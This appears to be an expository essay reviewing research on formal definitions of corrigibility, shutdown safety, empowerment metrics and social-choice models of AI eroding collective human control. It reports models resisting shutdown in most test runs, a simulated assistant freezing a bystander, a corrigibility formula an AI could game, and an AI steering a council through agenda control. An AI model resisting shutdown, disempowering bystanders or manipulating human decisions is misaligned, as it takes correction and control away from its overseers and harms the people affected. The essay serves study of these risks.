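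Obedience is the best candidate for an invariant because it doesn't depend on anyone's values. But it requires a definition of shutdown, because switching off an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has outsourced its work might achieve nothing.

### Building the priorities into the AI

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an AI that maximises a weighted sum of five separate utilities:

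1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a version of the attainable-utility penalty, calculated from what the AI believes about the world.
5. The task, worth between −B and B.

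The weights have to fall steeply enough that the task can't outweigh the safety terms. If B is 1 and the penalty for an irreversible step is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Lying then lowers the weighted total by 12, because the truthfulness term falls from +6 to −6. The AI could gain at most 7 from lying, with 5 from lower impact and 2 from the task.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy for this AI is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimise its impact, pursuing the task only within those limits. Unlike the original off-switch result, this doesn't require the AI to be uncertain or the person to be competent. It follows almost directly from the design, because the AI's utilities make waiting more valuable than any alternative. The difficulty is then to build an AI that actually has those utilities.

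Nayebi calls the ordering lexicographic, meaning a higher priority always wins, but finite weights only approximate this. With the weights above, an impact penalty of 0.1 counts as 0.5, so a gain of 0.6 on the task would outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues prove in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that no ordinary utility scale can express an absolute ban on ignoring a shutdown command, because no finite penalty would be large enough compared with the rewards for the task. They use strict priority instead in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). In more general settings, even strict priority needs surrounding infrastructure that can bring the system to a safe state.

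Nayebi also allows for errors in learning. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned utility, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the AI's policy falls short of the best one. The probability that the AI acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step in a single round is then at most

C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. In the example above, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.001, the bound is 1.6%, and if both are 0.01, it is 16%.

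These figures are useful, but they depend on the demanding assumption that the error is limited in every possible situation. The abstract instead states the condition as a mean-squared error, which can be small even if the error is large in a rare situation, such as an emergency in which someone needs to stop the AI. Testing on a sample of situations can't rule that out. The theorem also assumes that training has produced an AI that comes close to maximising the intended utility, and much of the worry about AI is that training won't do this.

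Nayebi's definition for repeated rounds comes close to an inductive invariant. In every round, a request to stop must lead to permanent shutdown. The AI must not interfere with the off switch or increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. Every subagent it creates must satisfy the same conditions from then on. "Loss of control" is a number between 0 and 1 that each action increases by an amount the designers set. This is a rare attempt to include gradual loss in a formal definition, although it can reflect only the risks the designers foresaw. The game's rules guarantee that a request to stop takes effect, so a verifier would have to establish this separately for a real system.

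The guarantees for repeated rounds are much weaker than the one-round theorem. Nayebi's conditions on the weights require the discount factor to be below 1/9, so the AI must give the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the present one. The bound on the probability of failure also includes a multiplier that grows more than ninefold with each round. With a discount factor of 0.1, the multiplier exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the bound is above 100% unless the errors are tiny. Even if none of these failures occurs, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of the loss of control passing one half within ten rounds is at most 98.8%.

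Nayebi also claims a net benefit for people, but this result assumes vigilance and caution as Carey and Everitt define them. Over repeated rounds, the result's condition can hold only if the AI achieves the maximum task value in every situation and makes no errors.

### Replies from 2026

The published version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also relies on short-sightedness. Its method trains an AI to predict the reward it would get if it could block corrections at no cost, and to choose each action by that prediction alone. Actually blocking a correction gains the AI nothing, because the prediction already assumes it can block corrections. The paper reports corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models prompted with the idea. It also proves that the transformed goals perform as well as any corrigible goal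 can.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer suggests giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Developers would run it inside a weak barrier within a stronger one, and it could reach a shutdown button by breaking out of the weak barrier. If the AI always becomes capable of breaking out before it reaches a dangerous level of capability, it will switch itself off before it becomes dangerous. This informal theorem requires that capabilities don't jump suddenly, that the AI really pursues the goal, and that people don't continue after a shutdown. The last assumption seems the weakest, since a company that has spent heavily on a system has good reason to try again.

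In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the problem is as hard as this literature suggests, and argues that proposed solutions greatly reduce performance. In his view, whether that loss is justified depends on how much AI systems would resist shutdown and why. He examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that an AI that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to stop people from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the AI cares only about results, not about whether it has manipulated the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses reject this assumption. Nayebi's design rejects it by directly penalising interference with the switch.

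Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that we can learn little from the experiment about situations in which an AI's actions would be catastrophic. That is fair, and these models are no longer the most capable.

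*ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test. Such tests can find disobedience, but Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires certainty, so a 2% failure rate violates it just as a 72% rate does.

### Measuring how correctable an AI is

An invariant is either true or false, but some systems are easier to correct than others. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), Turner proposed measuring how correctable an AI is by the channel capacity from a person's current policy to the AI's policy at a later time. This is a form of empowerment in which the outcome is the AI's own policy. If the resident can replace the assistant's rule with any of four rules, the capacity is 2 bits. If the assistant disables the controls before she can use them, the capacity is zero.

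The measure shares empowerment's faults. An assistant that always installed a different rule from the one the resident chose would still score 2 bits, as long as no two choices led to the same rule. Letting her change trivial details of the assistant's behaviour would raise the score. The measure also doesn't account for what people have to give up to make a correction, so an AI that killed someone and then adopted the policy she had requested could score highly. Turner doesn't present the measure as a solution to corrigibility and thinks it would be unsafe for a capable AI to maximise it.

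*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines a different quantity, "corrective leverage", as the degree to which a limited correction leads to a general change in an AI rather than a local patch. For example, if the resident reports that pressing B produced C, an assistant with low corrective leverage might fix button B and keep shifting the others. The paper also defines "teachability", the capacity to keep learning from human corrections through any permitted sequence of self-modifications. Teachability has the form of an invariant, and an AI that loses the ability to learn from corrections violates it even if it has no intention to resist them.

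Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure corrigibility as a whole. He defined a person's power as how much better things go, by her own values, when her actions follow from those values than when they follow from randomly chosen ones. In his example, a queen whose servants get her order right 70% of the time has a power of about 31, on a scale where meals are worth between −100 and 100. If they ignore her orders, work out her favourite dish from her body language and serve it, her power is 0. He defined an AI's corrigibility as the power it adds compared with doing nothing, multiplied by how closely people's values resemble what they would have been if it had done nothing.

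Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong. He noted, for example, that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy with people, in case this changed their values. About a year later he reported a much worse flaw. The formula subtracts the value, to one person, of the outcomes when actions follow from someone else's values. An AI can increase the difference by making the world terrible whenever a person's actions match her values, which they usually do. Harms now recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. He had published it with its derivation, and apparently none of the researchers who read it had noticed the problem, which is a good reason to have other people deliberately look for flaws in a measure before anyone trains an AI on it.

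### Oversight without influence

The queen's mind-reading servants resemble the always-A assistant in the permit office. The resident wants A on 90% of days, so the assistant gives her an average of 0.9 a day. If she stops it, she gets the right permit every time but loses 0.2 to the effort, which leaves 0.8. A vigilant resident will never stop the assistant if she has to decide before she knows which permit she will need that day and has to make the effort again each day.

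This assistant meets all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions. The stop control works, the resident uses it whenever that would be better for her, and stopping is worth more than 0. The assistant is also non-obstructive for changes that preserve her vigilance. If she came to want B on 90% of days, she would stop the assistant. But the button she presses each day doesn't affect which permit she gets.

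She has oversight but no daily influence. The reverse is also possible. With a faithful relay and a disconnected stop control, she has 2 bits of empowerment and gets every permit she asks for, but she has no protection if the assistant later changes its rule.

If she learned what she needed before deciding, she would stop the assistant on the days when she wanted B, C or D, and her average would rise to 0.98. A vigilant resident who has to decide before learning this tolerates any assistant that ignores her buttons, as long as it guesses right on at least 80% of days. That threshold falls as stopping the assistant takes more effort.

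A longer horizon can change the conclusions about both oversight and influence. If the resident makes the effort only once and then has direct service permanently, stopping the assistant is worth 2.8 over three days, compared with 2.7 for leaving it in place. A vigilant resident who looked three days ahead would therefore stop it. If she has to make the effort every day, looking further ahead makes no difference.

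Counting the stop control as a move raises her empowerment from 0 to 2 bits, as in the earlier two-move calculation, even if she never finds it worth using. A specification should therefore include an invariant that keeps the control working and also require a minimum level of influence, calculated without the stop control and with the assistant still in place. Otherwise, an office could take away all her everyday choices and cite the stop control as proof that she still had them.

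## What changes when many people share the same world?

So far only one resident has used the permit office. Suppose a neighbour starts using it too, and the office issues exactly one permit a day. If only one of them presses a button, she gets the permit she asked for. If both do, the assistant tosses a coin to decide whose request to grant. If neither does, it picks a person and a permit at random.

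An auditor who assumes that the neighbour stays at home gives the resident an attainment power of 2 bits, because she can get any of the four permits. The neighbour, measured in the same way, also has 2 bits. Together, these scores suggest that each can choose any permit, which would allow 16 combinations, but there are only eight possible outcomes because just one of the four permits goes to one of the two people.

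The scores drop once the auditor accounts for the other person. If both women want a permit every day, each succeeds half the time and has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If the neighbour wants one only half the days, the resident succeeds 75% of the time and has 1.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham avoid the worst of the double counting by averaging over the goals other people might have, but one person's score then depends on a model of everyone else.

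It also depends on whose request the assistant grants first. If that is always the resident's, she has 2 bits again, and the neighbour gets nothing on any day when both press.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study assistants that serve one person (the user) in a space that someone else (the bystander) shares. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole run, giving later steps less weight. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant in the same surroundings. The bystander's disempowerment is the difference:

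D = J(reference) − J(trained)

where J is the total. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered her, whether or not anyone intended it.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this happens. They call an action a local trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference does (again giving later steps less weight), and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. If ηδ is greater than ε, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference. For example, if she loses 0.2 bits in each of five extra trade-offs and gains at most 0.6 bits elsewhere, her net loss is at least 0.4 bits. The result follows almost directly from the definitions,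 because ε covers every other effect. But it implies that an auditor has to check how often the assistant makes such trade-offs, as well as whether the environment allows them.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grids with walls and movable boxes, to see how often disempowerment occurs. The user and the bystander each walk towards a target square, score a point on arrival and then get a new target. The assistant learns by trial and error either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They generated 100 layouts of 5 × 5 squares for each of four sets of abilities, and compared the trained assistant with one that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

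| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to freeze her, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that she would move at random. So the lower figure results from a modelling assumption, and neither objective gave any weight to the bystander's interests.

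Most of these percentages are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help bystanders as to harm them would score about 50%, and only the 96% is far above that. The percentages also depend on the baseline, which is an assistant that moves boxes at random. In one layout the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the assistant leaves her there because the user never needs that square. This counts as disempowerment because the random assistant would sometimes have freed her, even though she is no worse off than she would be with no assistant at all.

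The people in these grids are simulated and do not adapt. A real bystander might complain, find another route or get an assistant of her own, though an assistant wouldn't necessarily help. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. If the resident and the neighbour each had an assistant that queued outside the permit office all night, both assistants would be doing what their owners wanted, but there would still be only one permit a day.

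Yang and colleagues also tried training an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The new objective increased her empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user scored significantly fewer points and the bystander significantly more. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two people equally, but they say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

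### Adding up influence fairly

Heitzig and Potham combine the attainment power I of everyone affected into a single number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person contributes 2^(−ξI), which we can think of as her shortfall. It is 1 for someone with 0 bits and approaches 0 as her power grows. The positive parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a P of −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the total is still 4 bits, but P falls to −log₂(⅛ + ½), or about 0.68.

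This can change what the assistant does in the permit office. Suppose both women want a permit every day, and "no permit yet" also counts as a goal, as in the 2026 version of the measure. If the resident always goes first, she has 2.32 bits and the neighbour has 0. If the assistant tosses a coin instead, each has 1 bit. An assistant that maximised the simple sum would favour the resident, because the total is then 2.32 bits rather than 2. One that maximised P would toss the coin, because P is 0 with the coin and −0.26 when the resident always goes first.

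The formula follows from axioms, several of which are standard in welfare economics. P depends only on how much power individuals have, not on who they are. It rises when anyone gains power, or when someone passes power to a weaker person without ending up weaker than them. More unusual axioms require that adding a person with unlimited power leave P unchanged, and that some losses be so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person could make up for them.

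This gives strong protection to a person's last bit of choice. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, so their shortfalls add up to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). One of them then drops to 0 bits. Her shortfall is now 1, and however much the other k gain, theirs never quite reach zero, so the new total is more than 1. The change therefore lowers P whenever (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, or in other words whenever

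k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can justify taking away her last bit. The same holds for gains to seven others with ξ = 3, and for gains to a million others with a ξ of about 20.

### Is this the right way to count?

Such a high ξ can justify large total losses for a small gain to one person. Suppose one person has 1 bit and a million others have 2 bits each. With ξ = 20, giving her another 0.05 bits would justify taking about 0.03 bits from each of the others, or some 30,000 bits in total. Heitzig and Potham accept that this degree of inequality aversion might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. That defence is reasonable for protecting someone's last remaining choice, but much less convincing for small gains to someone who already has choices. The formula has no threshold at which the protection stops.

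Measuring options in bits is also a value judgement. Suppose one person goes from 10 bits to 9, losing half of about a thousand options, while another goes from 1 bit to 2, gaining two options. The formula compares proportions, so it treats this as a transfer of one bit and therefore as an improvement. Comparing proportions seems sensible if most of the thousand options are minor variants of each other, but less so if they are all different careers.

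More strangely, every new person lowers P. If a third person joins two others, and all three have 2 bits, P falls from 1 to 0.42, although nobody has lost anything. Under the axiom about unlimited power, adding someone with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone with less must lower it. An AI that maximised P would therefore have a reason to discourage births, and an auditor using P to compare a growing town from year to year would record a decline even if no resident had lost power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, are likely to cause difficulties in very large settings.

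Ignoring who people are prevents favouritism, but it also means ignoring how they gained their power. If an elected mayor and a usurper swapped places, P would stay the same.

### Time and risk

An AI's actions also affect how much power people will have later. Heitzig and Potham add up the future values of P in a similar way, with a discount γ for each step, and then average over the different courses that events might take:

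L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

where u counts the steps from now, and η and ρ are positive. Their axioms would also have allowed formulas that are neutral towards uneven or uncertain power, or even favour it. They chose this one because it penalises both. With η = ρ = 1, for instance, a certain P of 2 at a single moment is worth 2, while an equal chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 0.91. Given a world model, one can compute L by working backwards from the end states, or approximate it with a form of reinforcement learning for several agents, as Heitzig and Potham had proposed for their 2025 version.

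The formula handles slow losses well even though it discounts the future, because its penalty grows exponentially as P falls. With γ = 0.99 per year and η = 1, if P falls steadily by more than about 0.015 bits a year, the penalty outgrows the discount, and each year weighs more heavily in the sum than the year before. This is useful in a measure meant to catch gradual disempowerment.

The measure handles turn-taking less well. Suppose one person has 3 bits and another has 1, and they swap every year. P is the same every year whether they swap or not, so L has the same value for turn-taking as for permanent inequality. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the results across people. With ξ above 1, this version would score turn-taking higher than permanent inequality. They chose to combine people's power first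 for mostly pragmatic reasons, one of which is that this gives a figure for people's current power.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using these figures to limit an AI that has some other task. The AI could take an action only if people's expected long-term power afterwards were at least as high as it would be if P stayed at its present level forever. But this baseline moves with P, so if P fell in a way the AI failed to predict, the lower level would become the new standard. Requiring L never to drop below its starting value would avoid this, although they warn that this requirement might be impossible to satisfy.

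### When everyone could win

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to several players. A player's POWER is the highest reward she could expect if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over the goals she might have.

The main result is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. The bound holds because each player's POWER is at least her expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to c. A player's POWER exceeds her expected reward only when she could do better by changing her own strategy.

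This explains the double counting in the permit office. Suppose each woman cares only about getting a permit, which is worth 1 to her, so the rewards always add up to 1. If both stay at home, each could guarantee herself a permit by going to the office, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both press every day, each has a POWER of ½ and the total is 1.

Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take more of the opportunities available to them. An agent that improves its play lowers its opponents' POWER without raising its own. This loss of POWER may not be disempowerment. Suppose an AI reminds both women to go to the office. Their combined POWER halves, yet each still gets a permit on half of the days, as she did when both stayed at home. They have lost only the chance to benefit from each other's absence. A regulator who treated any fall in total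 POWER as harm would end up opposing help that corrects people's mistakes.

Turner first considered defining power as the ability to get your way even against the other players' best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. The definition is still useful for a specification because if each person has a strategy that secures her a certain amount whatever the others do, everyone can use those strategies at once, so the secured amounts can never add up to more than there is. In the office, each woman can secure ½ by pressing. But in a large society almost nobody can secure much against everyone else combined, so the guarantee may be of little use.

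People's interests are rarely completely opposed. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), places constant-sum games at one extreme and games in which everyone gets the same payoff at the other. Stavrianos suspected that in same-payoff games each player has as much POWER as she could have, but this can't be true for every set of strategies. Suppose two friends both prefer café B to café A, but each goes to A because the other does. Neither can do better by switching alone, even though they want the same thing.

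### Other people as noise

Empowerment can be extended to groups too. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everybody else's actions as interference. In the simplest case, with a single quantity to control, their formula for an agent's empowerment in bits reduces to

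E = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + J))

where S is the strength of the agent's own signal, N is ordinary noise and J is interference from others. If S is 15 and N is 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. A neighbour who adds interference of 4 reduces this to 1 bit. Each agent adjusts its signal to the interference it currently receives, and the calculation repeats until nobody can improve by changing alone.

Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each trying to maximise its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it swung upright and held the other down. When their strengths were similar, both could swing upright, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would. If the right-hand pendulum instead maximised the left-hand pendulum's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum could swing upright in many cases where it could not alone. So maximising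 empowerment can lead to domination or help, depending on the balance of strength and on whose empowerment the agents maximise.

The results from a simulated flock of 125 agents matter more for human institutions. As agents following ordinary flocking rules gradually lined up with their neighbours, their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment instead, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a separate run with 100 agents, all the others maximised the empowerment of one "leader". They lined up together while the leader moved against them.

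The measure treats agreement as a loss because it counts only each agent's control over its own heading. People who agree to drive on the same side of the road also give up some control of this kind, and can travel much further as a result. The simulations show what an AI might work towards if its designers told it to keep everyone's individual empowerment high but measured the wrong quantity. They don't predict how people would behave, because they simulate physical systems with simplified dynamics.

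### What people can do together

Suppose the resident and the neighbour share a courtyard that opens either in the morning or in the evening. Each presses one of two buttons without seeing what the other does. If the buttons match, the courtyard opens in the morning, and if they differ, it opens in the evening. As long as the neighbour is equally likely to press either button, each opening time has a probability of ½ whichever button the resident presses. The same is true for the neighbour. Each of them has an empowerment of 0 and an attainment power of −1 bit. But if they talk beforehand, they can choose the opening time together.

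Now suppose an AI system replaces this rule with a coin toss. The two women lose all their control over the courtyard, but every individual score stays the same. No formula that takes only these scores as input could detect the change, whether it uses their sum, their minimum or P.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the remedy of giving each group of people its own power score, based on the goals it could attain collectively, and calculating P from the scores of all groups. The pair would then have 1 bit under the original rule and −1 bit under the coin toss. Logicians who study power in games treat groups similarly, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasoning About Power in Games* describe a direct connection between a coalition's choices and sets of outcomes. The difficulty with this remedy is the number of groups, since twenty people can form more than a million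 and forty can form more than a trillion.

Each group also needs a human model of how its members coordinate. An AI system that kept the two women from talking would leave both buttons working but still take away their control of the courtyard. Shah and colleagues cite research on ants that carry loads together, in which one briefly informed ant can redirect the group through a maze that no single ant could solve. They suggest that groups whose members all have high empowerment may be especially easy to steer towards a goal. If they are right, an AI could also steer such a group easily, so the specification would have to define who may steer it.

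A group can score highly as a whole and still depend on one member. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training AI agents only to do well together can concentrate power so much that one agent's failure ruins the result for all. They propose penalising that concentration during training. An auditor could apply the same idea to a town by calculating what its residents could still do together if any one person or AI system stopped cooperating.

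Some joint abilities also need limits. If two residents can together take away a third resident's permits, protecting every group's power would protect that ability too. Someone therefore has to decide which groups should be decisive on which questions. A group is decisive on a question if its members' agreement is enough to settle it.

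## Can collective human control of a state be specified?

Suppose a council of five makes the permit office's rules by majority vote. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide, can start from the voting rule alone to find out who controls the council, without studying what its members know and want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines such a rule as a mapping from every possible combination of votes to a collective decision. Because the mapping doesn't include why anyone voted as they did, an auditor can work it out from the council's statutes, without the human model that attainment power needs.

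Any three members of the council are decisive, whatever the other two do. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The council has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. A member has a veto if no group is decisive without her. Nobody on this council has a veto. If the statutes also required the chair's consent, the chair would have one, and there would be six minimal coalitions, each made up of the chair and two others.

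### How decisiveness can concentrate

When there are more than two options, majority rule can fail to pick a winner because each option loses to another. Suppose the council must allocate scarce permits by queue, lottery or need. Two members rank the options in that order. Two others prefer the lottery, then need, then the queue, and the fifth prefers need, then the queue, then the lottery. The queue beats the lottery by three votes to two, the lottery beats need by four to one, and need beats the queue by three to two. Nicolas de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

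The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem lists five conditions that no rule can meet together:

1. It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a consistent collective ranking.
3. It ranks one option above another whenever everybody does.
4. It ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair.
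5. It has no dictator.

The usual proof repeatedly shrinks a decisive group. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 are decisive under a rule that meets the first four conditions. Member 1 ranks the options queue, lottery, need. Members 2 and 3 rank them lottery, need, queue, and members 4 and 5 rank them need, queue, lottery. The first three all prefer the lottery to need, so the council does too. If the council also ranks the queue above need, member 1 has prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, it must rank the lottery above the queue to be consistent, and then members 2 and 3 have prevailed against everyone else. The remaining conditions make the smaller group decisive on every pair of options, and repeating the argument eventually leaves one decisive person.

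The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if the collective ranking has to be consistent in its preferences but not in its ties, power can rest with an oligarchy instead of a dictator. An oligarchy here is a group that decides every question on which its members agree, and in which each member can block the others.

Both theorems concern which rules are logically possible, and neither predicts that power in a real state will drift towards fewer people. Majority rule avoids both results because it can produce cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A council must still decide something, so when there is a cycle, the order in which it votes on the options often determines the outcome.

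### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses decisive coalitions to track the loss of collective human control. It proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions and their composition. It also describes three pathways by which AI can reduce human control. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, and AI agenda control lets AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

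The council shows why a single metric would not be enough. If automation cut it from five human members to three, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three people to two, and their number would fall from ten to three. Each coalition would still be entirely human, so an auditor who checked only composition would see no change.

AI enfranchisement has the opposite effect. As the table shows, when AI systems take over seats one at a time, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same and only their composition changes.

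| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member eliminates six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI members, the three people can decide without AI support only if they all agree. With three, the AI members can decide without human support, and the two people can't block a decision.

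People can lose some control of a council even if they keep all their seats. If the council kept its five human members and added two AI members, a majority would rise from three votes to four. The people could still decide on their own, but only if four of the five agreed.

Older measures of voting power miss the change shown in the table. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's vote changes the result if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. On the council, this happens when the other four members split evenly, which they do in 6 of 16 combinations, or 37.5%. For the Shapley–Shubik index, members join a coalition one at a time, and each member's score is the share of all possible orders in which her joining gives the coalition a majority. The third member to join always does this, so each member scores one fifth.

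Both indices depend only on the voting rule, so a seat's score is the same whether a person or an AI system occupies it. The combined Shapley–Shubik score of the human seats falls by 20 percentage points each time an AI system replaces a person, for example from 60% with two AI members to 40% with three, but it doesn't show when people lose the ability to decide by themselves.

An auditor could partly repair the indices by treating members who always vote together as a single voter. If the two AI members are copies of the same system and never disagree, their joint vote changes the result in 75% of combinations, and each person's figure falls from 37.5% to 25%. With three copies, the joint vote's figure is 100% and each person's is zero. But the statutes don't show who votes together, so the auditor would also need evidence about the members' behaviour.

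### How informative is the terminal state?

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state of this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This has the same structure as Gibbard's oligarchy, and it is a dictatorship when the coalition has only one member. They suggest that monitors measure how far an institution is from this end state.

The end state alone is a poor test of human control. Five human members who could act only unanimously would form a single minimal coalition, decisive for every choice, and so match the end state without having lost anything to AI. If five AI members decided by majority, there would be ten minimal coalitions, which doesn't match the end state even though humans would have no control. A monitor therefore has to combine distance from the end state with the composition metric.

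The end state's mathematical structure doesn't make it irreversible either, since a coalition that is decisive for all choices could choose to give its power back. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why this might not happen: the AI systems would have to agree, people might no longer have the skills to take over from them, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. These forecasts are plausible, but they need evidence from real institutions.

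Gafni (2025) studies groups that use a voting rule to decide whether to replace that same rule. In one case, where members expect all votes to be independent and equally likely to go either way, only a dictatorship is safe from replacement.

The council shows why majority rule is vulnerable under these assumptions. Each of the five members expects to be on the winning side about 69% of the time. If three of them exclude the other two and decide by majority among themselves, each of the three expects to win 75% of the time. This would give three people a reason to exclude two AI members, or three AI members with preferences of their own a reason to exclude two people. The calculation leaves out that real members also care about legitimacy and about what happens to those they exclude.

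### Participation thresholds

Moon and Boudreaux's most practical recommendation is a minimum level of human presence in decisive coalitions. They want policymakers to consider such thresholds for democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, and to adjust them to each domain's requirements for legitimacy and reversibility. They also recommend that developers evaluate how AI systems affect human decision-making, and that organisations track the composition of coalitions over time. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. All of these are proposals, unlike the formal end state, and the model doesn't determine how high a threshold should be.

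A threshold of this kind can at least be checked, but having people in every decisive coalition doesn't ensure that they can pass laws without AI support. Suppose a law needs a majority in each of two five-seat chambers, one entirely human and the other with three AI members. People hold seven of the ten seats, and every decisive coalition includes at least three people. But no all-human coalition is decisive, because the second chamber can't pass anything without an AI vote. People can block any law but can't pass one by themselves, not even a law to remove the AI members.

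A better threshold would therefore require some all-human coalition to be decisive, at least on whether to remove AI systems from the process. This requirement could be an invariant, like the working stop control, provided that no permitted change to the voting rules could break it.

### Who writes the options?

Agenda control can take power from a council whose members are all human. Return to the five members who disagree about queue, lottery and need. An AI system with no vote schedules two ballots, with the winner of the first going into the second, and the members vote each time for the option they prefer. The system can produce any of the three results:

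- For the queue, it starts with lottery against need. The lottery wins and then loses to the queue.
- For the lottery, it starts with need against queue. Need wins and then loses to the lottery.
- For need, it starts with queue against lottery. The queue wins and then loses to need.

All ten minimal coalitions remain entirely human. The members could notice this kind of manipulation, since they know their own preferences and can see the order of the ballots. Boudreaux worries more about an AI system that leaves options out, because people may never learn that those options existed.

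Measuring decisiveness over everything the council could lawfully do, including options that never reach a ballot, reveals this kind of power. The effectivity function from game theory is suited to this. For each group, it lists the sets of outcomes to which the group can confine the result. Suppose the AI system puts only the queue and the lottery on the ballot, and nobody else may add an option. Any three members can force either of these, but all five together can't force allocation by need. The AI system therefore has a veto over that option, although it has no vote. If the statutes let any three members add an option, the AI system formally loses its veto, but the missing option will still stay off the ballot unless someone thinks of it.

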